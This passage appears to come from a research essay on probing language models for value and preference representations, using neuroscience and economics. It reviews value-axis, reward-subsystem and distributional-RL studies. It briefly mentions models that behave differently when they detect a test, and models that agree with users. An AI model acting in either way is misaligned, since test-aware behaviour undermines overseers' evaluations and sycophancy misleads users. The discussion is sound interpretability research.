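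One test of this used simulated subjects, which were copies of one network trained from different random starting points. Plain linear regression predicted one copy from another only moderately well. A mapping that took account of how each unit transforms its input predicted better and distinguished the layers more clearly. A flexible seven-layer network predicted about as well as that mapping but distinguished the layers poorly. Researchers can therefore use experiments, rather than taste, to decide how strict the mapping should be.

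Nobody appears to have run such a comparison for value. It would need offers that mean something to both monkeys and language models. A good match would suggest that a model organises offers as monkeys do, but it wouldn't establish that a given probe reads the signal the model uses to choose. Establishing that would require steering and deletion experiments on the model itself.

### The argument from reward

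Brain evidence is more useful as an argument that value representations are likely to exist in learned models. When an agent earns reward only at the end of a long task, the outcome doesn't show which steps helped. An estimate of future reward solves this problem. If the estimate rises after a step, the step was probably good, and the agent can learn from it immediately. Training that rewards success should therefore favour systems that form such estimates. Animals face the same problem, and their brains contain signals that resemble these estimates.

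*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* gives a mathematical version. For an ideal agent that maximises reward while keeping its choices somewhat random, the probability π of each action a in situation s satisfies

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ

Here V is the value of the situation and τ sets how random the choices are. Such an agent's policy therefore contains information about action values. But choices depend only on the differences between action values, and V cancels out of those, so the agent doesn't need to represent how good its situation is. The equation also holds only for an ideal agent, and the paper offers it as motivation rather than proof.

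The simulated learner that updates its policy directly shows that good choices don't require values. The argument from reward can raise the probability that a trained model represents value, but it applies equally to every probe of that model, so a researcher can't use it to determine whether her probe has found the representation or something correlated with it.

Direct evidence from models is more useful, but some of it doesn't fit the argument. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B simple tasks in which it could learn from rewards described in the prompt. They found features that closely matched prediction errors, and altering these features affected how the model computed errors and action values. The model had been trained only to predict text, so such signals don't require reward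 training. Tracking what a player expects can help a model predict the player's next move as they learn a game, so the value could belong to a character in the text.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a model's estimate of its own success. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant had to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and received +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the assistant had discovered the rule, they took its next paragraph and compared Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the words that satisfied the rule. The average difference is their "value axis".

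The axis separated the two parts of the paragraph with a score above 0.95 for rules it hadn't been fitted to, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That result is weaker than it looks, because the "after" words always come later in the paragraph and the axis might track position. The steering results are harder to explain by position. When Jiang and colleagues pushed activations towards high value during mathematics problems, Qwen more often said that its answer would be correct and less often stopped to reconsider, and pushing the other way had the opposite effects. When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the effect on "yes" reversed, so the push didn't simply make Qwen more likely to agree.

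This axis is probably the closest thing in a language model to value in the reinforcement-learning sense, but it doesn't measure what the model favours. When Jiang and colleagues raised the value of an option in the user's message, Qwen did not pick it more often. They conclude that the axis reflects confidence in the model's current course, not how desirable an option is. Gilg and colleagues got the opposite result in Gemma, where adding their preference vector to the words describing a task changed the model's choices.

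Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list. After training, the preferred word had the highest value in 36.2 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent. Someone using the axis to detect the trained preference would have missed it in nearly two-thirds of trials.

### From algorithms to dopamine neurons

Distributional reinforcement learning is a good example of how AI and neuroscience should share ideas. In 2017, AI researchers reported that agents learned to play Atari games better when they predicted the range of possible rewards instead of only the average. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney et al., 2020) asked whether dopamine neurons do something similar.

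In the version they tested, many predictors learn side by side, and each has one learning rate for good surprises (α⁺) and another for bad ones (α⁻). If a reward is 0 or 10 with equal chances, a predictor settles where the two kinds of update cancel out:

V = 10α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

With equal learning rates, V settles at 5. A predictor that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles at 7.5, and one that learns three times as fast from bad surprises settles at 2.5. For a guaranteed reward of 5, all three settle at 5. The spread of the predictors therefore distinguishes the gamble from the guaranteed reward, while their average is 5 in both cases.

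On the standard account, every dopamine neuron signals the same prediction error, so all of them should switch from firing below their normal rate to firing above it at the same size of reward. If they instead work like the side-by-side predictors, the switching point should vary between neurons, and those with high switching points should respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones. Dabney and colleagues found both patterns in recordings from mice that received rewards of seven sizes at random. They also reconstructed the approximate distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses.

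The algorithm's success at Atari gave researchers a reason to look in the brain, but their evidence came from recordings of mouse neurons. Likewise, a hypothesis about models that comes from brain research needs to be tested in models. A researcher could, for instance, look for several directions in a language model whose readings match for guaranteed outcomes but differ for gambles. If she found none, the mouse recordings would not be a reason to keep the hypothesis for that model.

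### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in a language model

The reward-subsystem paper borrows its terms from neuroscience, but its "neurons" are single coordinates of the residual stream. "Value neurons" are the coordinates that best predict whether the model will eventually give a correct answer. "Dopamine neurons" are those that best predict how much each new paragraph of reasoning raises or lowers the chance of success. The paper states that these labels describe similar computational roles and do not establish a biological correspondence.

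Its main direct result is that fewer than 1 per cent of the coordinates predict success about as well as all of them. The predictions are only modestly accurate. Before a model begins its answer, value neurons score an average of 0.67 (chance is 0.5) across four models and two sets of problems, while the length of the question alone scores 0.62. In the smallest model, question length predicts success better than the value neurons on both sets.

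Deletion had a much larger effect. Setting the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one layer to zero reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37 per cent, depending on the layer. Zeroing random coordinates changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, and zeroing coordinates chosen by a probe for next-word prediction had a similarly small effect.

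These results suggest that the coordinates matter, though perhaps not because they carry value. A model could stop representing how well it was doing and still be able to multiply, so a fall to 1.2 per cent looks more like general damage. The researchers reply that recall of facts hardly changed, but they tested this only in the layer where deletion had harmed mathematics least. Long reasoning is also more fragile than recall. If damage left each step with a 97 per cent chance of being right, a 30-step solution would be right only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a one-step answer.

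The paper names two further confounds. A different sample of answers might select different coordinates, and the selected ones may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. In one layer, zeroing the value neurons did more harm than zeroing other coordinates known for large or unusual activations. This makes overlap a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

In the same paper, the top 1 per cent of coordinates in the original model had an overlap of about 0.28 with those in each of two versions that had since received reward training, compared with 0.005 for random choices. This bears on the argument from reward, because reward training doesn't seem to have created whatever these coordinates represent.

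Every result would still hold if the paper had called the parts "success-predicting coordinates". The names borrowed from neuroscience lead readers to expect that the parts belong to one system for pursuing reward, which most of the experiments didn't test.

### Borrowing the tests

Neuroscience is most useful to interpretability researchers as a source of methods, although several of them need changing. The largest gain comes from being able to copy a model and rerun it. Researchers can restart a language model from the same word 100 times and count the successes, which estimates its chance of success to within about 5 percentage points. With an animal, they have to infer expected reward from past behaviour. The reward-subsystem researchers used such reruns to label paragraphs for their dopamine probe.

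They measured the model's actual chance of success, which may differ from its own estimate. An overconfident model might have an internal estimate of 0.9 and succeed half the time. A probe trained on outcomes would learn to predict 0.5 and could miss the internal estimate. To find that estimate, the researcher has to look at cases where the model's confidence differs from its success rate and check which one the probe tracks.

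Silencing can be done precisely in a model, but it needs more care there than in a brain. Neurons fall silent in normal brain activity, whereas a coordinate of the residual stream may never be near zero in ordinary use. In that case, setting it to zero both removes information and gives later layers an input unlike any in training. Replacing the coordinate with its average, or with its value on another prompt, separates these effects better.

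A persona prompt can stand in for devaluation, but it also adds words about the preference, which the activations will encode. A good control would mention the same dislike without attributing it to the model, for example in a story about someone else who hates cheese. A preference probe should respond much less to the story than to the persona.

Every activation in a model can be recorded, whereas a brain recording may miss important neurons that are out of the electrode's reach. But copies of a model don't count as separate subjects. A thousand runs of one model are like a thousand trials with one rat, so a claim about models in general requires several models, preferably trained separately.

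Brain findings can also suggest new checks. OFC neurons show range adaptation, so a researcher should check whether a probe's score for a task depends on which other tasks appear in the prompt. If it does, she can't compare scores across prompts, whatever causes this dependence in the model.

### The economists' objection

Economists have argued for two decades about whether brain data can reveal utility. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), hold that it can't, because utility in economics is only a summary of choices. A brain scan can't confirm or refute a theory with no claims about the brain. By the same reasoning, if a model's utilities only summarise its choices, a probe can't confirm or correct them.

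In *Neural activity reveals preferences without choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) scanned people who were looking at pictures of food without choosing anything, then used the scans to predict what those people would choose later. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the method is feasible, including for foods and people not used in the fitting. Gilg and colleagues' probe has much the same design, since it reads activations from a single task and predicts pairwise choices.

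The reply only partly meets the objection. Smith and colleagues needed real choices to fit their predictions and more real choices to check them, so choices remained the standard for judging the predictions. A probe is most attractive where choices are missing or untrustworthy, for example if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, but in those cases nobody can check the probe against choices.

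The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli has a different objection, which Petracca reports: the idea of neural utility has made the definition of utility less constrained, not more. Economists already distinguished between the utility they infer from choices and the pleasure an outcome brings, and now they have a third quantity to reconcile with both.

Petracca's subject illustrates the difficulty, since neuroeconomists disagree about whether the brain assigns utility to goods, such as a peach, or to actions, such as grasping it. Supporters of the goods view cite the OFC value signals that don't depend on the animal's movements, and some go further and define economic choice as essentially choice between goods. Petracca objects that this definition excludes many ordinary decisions, such as choosing a wine after picking up the bottles and reading the labels.

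Interpretability researchers could make a similar mistake by defining a model's preference as whatever the probe reads, because then no choice the model made could be evidence against the probe.

### Goals and errors

Behaviour has a problem of its own, which is one reason to want internal data. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) describe an agent as a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which is how it turns wants into actions. The planner includes any biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, and very different pairs can produce the same one:

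| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what it does | Perfectly |
| The opposite of what it does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By following fixed rules |

More observations can't distinguish the three pairs, because all three predict the same action in every possible situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because each pair takes little more to describe than the policy itself, while the true account of a person, with real goals and biases, is probably more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a goal or an error.

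Internal data can rule out some of the alternatives. If a model computes a number for each option, and raising the number makes it choose that option more often, "fixed rules" is a poor description of how it works. Recordings can also expose a mistaken belief behind a choice, and a researcher can then correct the belief inside the model and see whether the choice changes.

An agent that chooses as badly as possible is harder to rule out. Suppose the recorded number is r. Either r is value and the model picks the option with the most value, or −r is value and the model picks the option with the least. Every recording and intervention fits both accounts. To reject the second, the researcher has to assume that whatever makes a system choose an option counts towards favouring it. That assumption seems reasonable and is already part of the definition of internal values as states that help to cause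 choices, but it doesn't come from the data.

The same difficulty arises in less contrived cases. Suppose a signal for the user's opinion makes a model agree with the user. Tracing the signal from input to answer would explain the behaviour completely, but people could still disagree about whether the model wants to please or has a bias that interferes with its wish to be accurate. It would help to know whether the model gives up other things it favours to agree, and whether it stops agreeing once it can check the facts.

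The size of an intervention's effect also doesn't measure how strongly a system values something. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) tested this with choices generated by a rule whose weight on reward the researchers had set. They replaced the recorded rewards with another participant's rewards or with a constant 50, and measured how much the predicted choices changed. The two replacements changed the predictions by different amounts even when the researchers used the true rule to make them. So a larger steering effect in one of two models doesn't show that it has the stronger preference.
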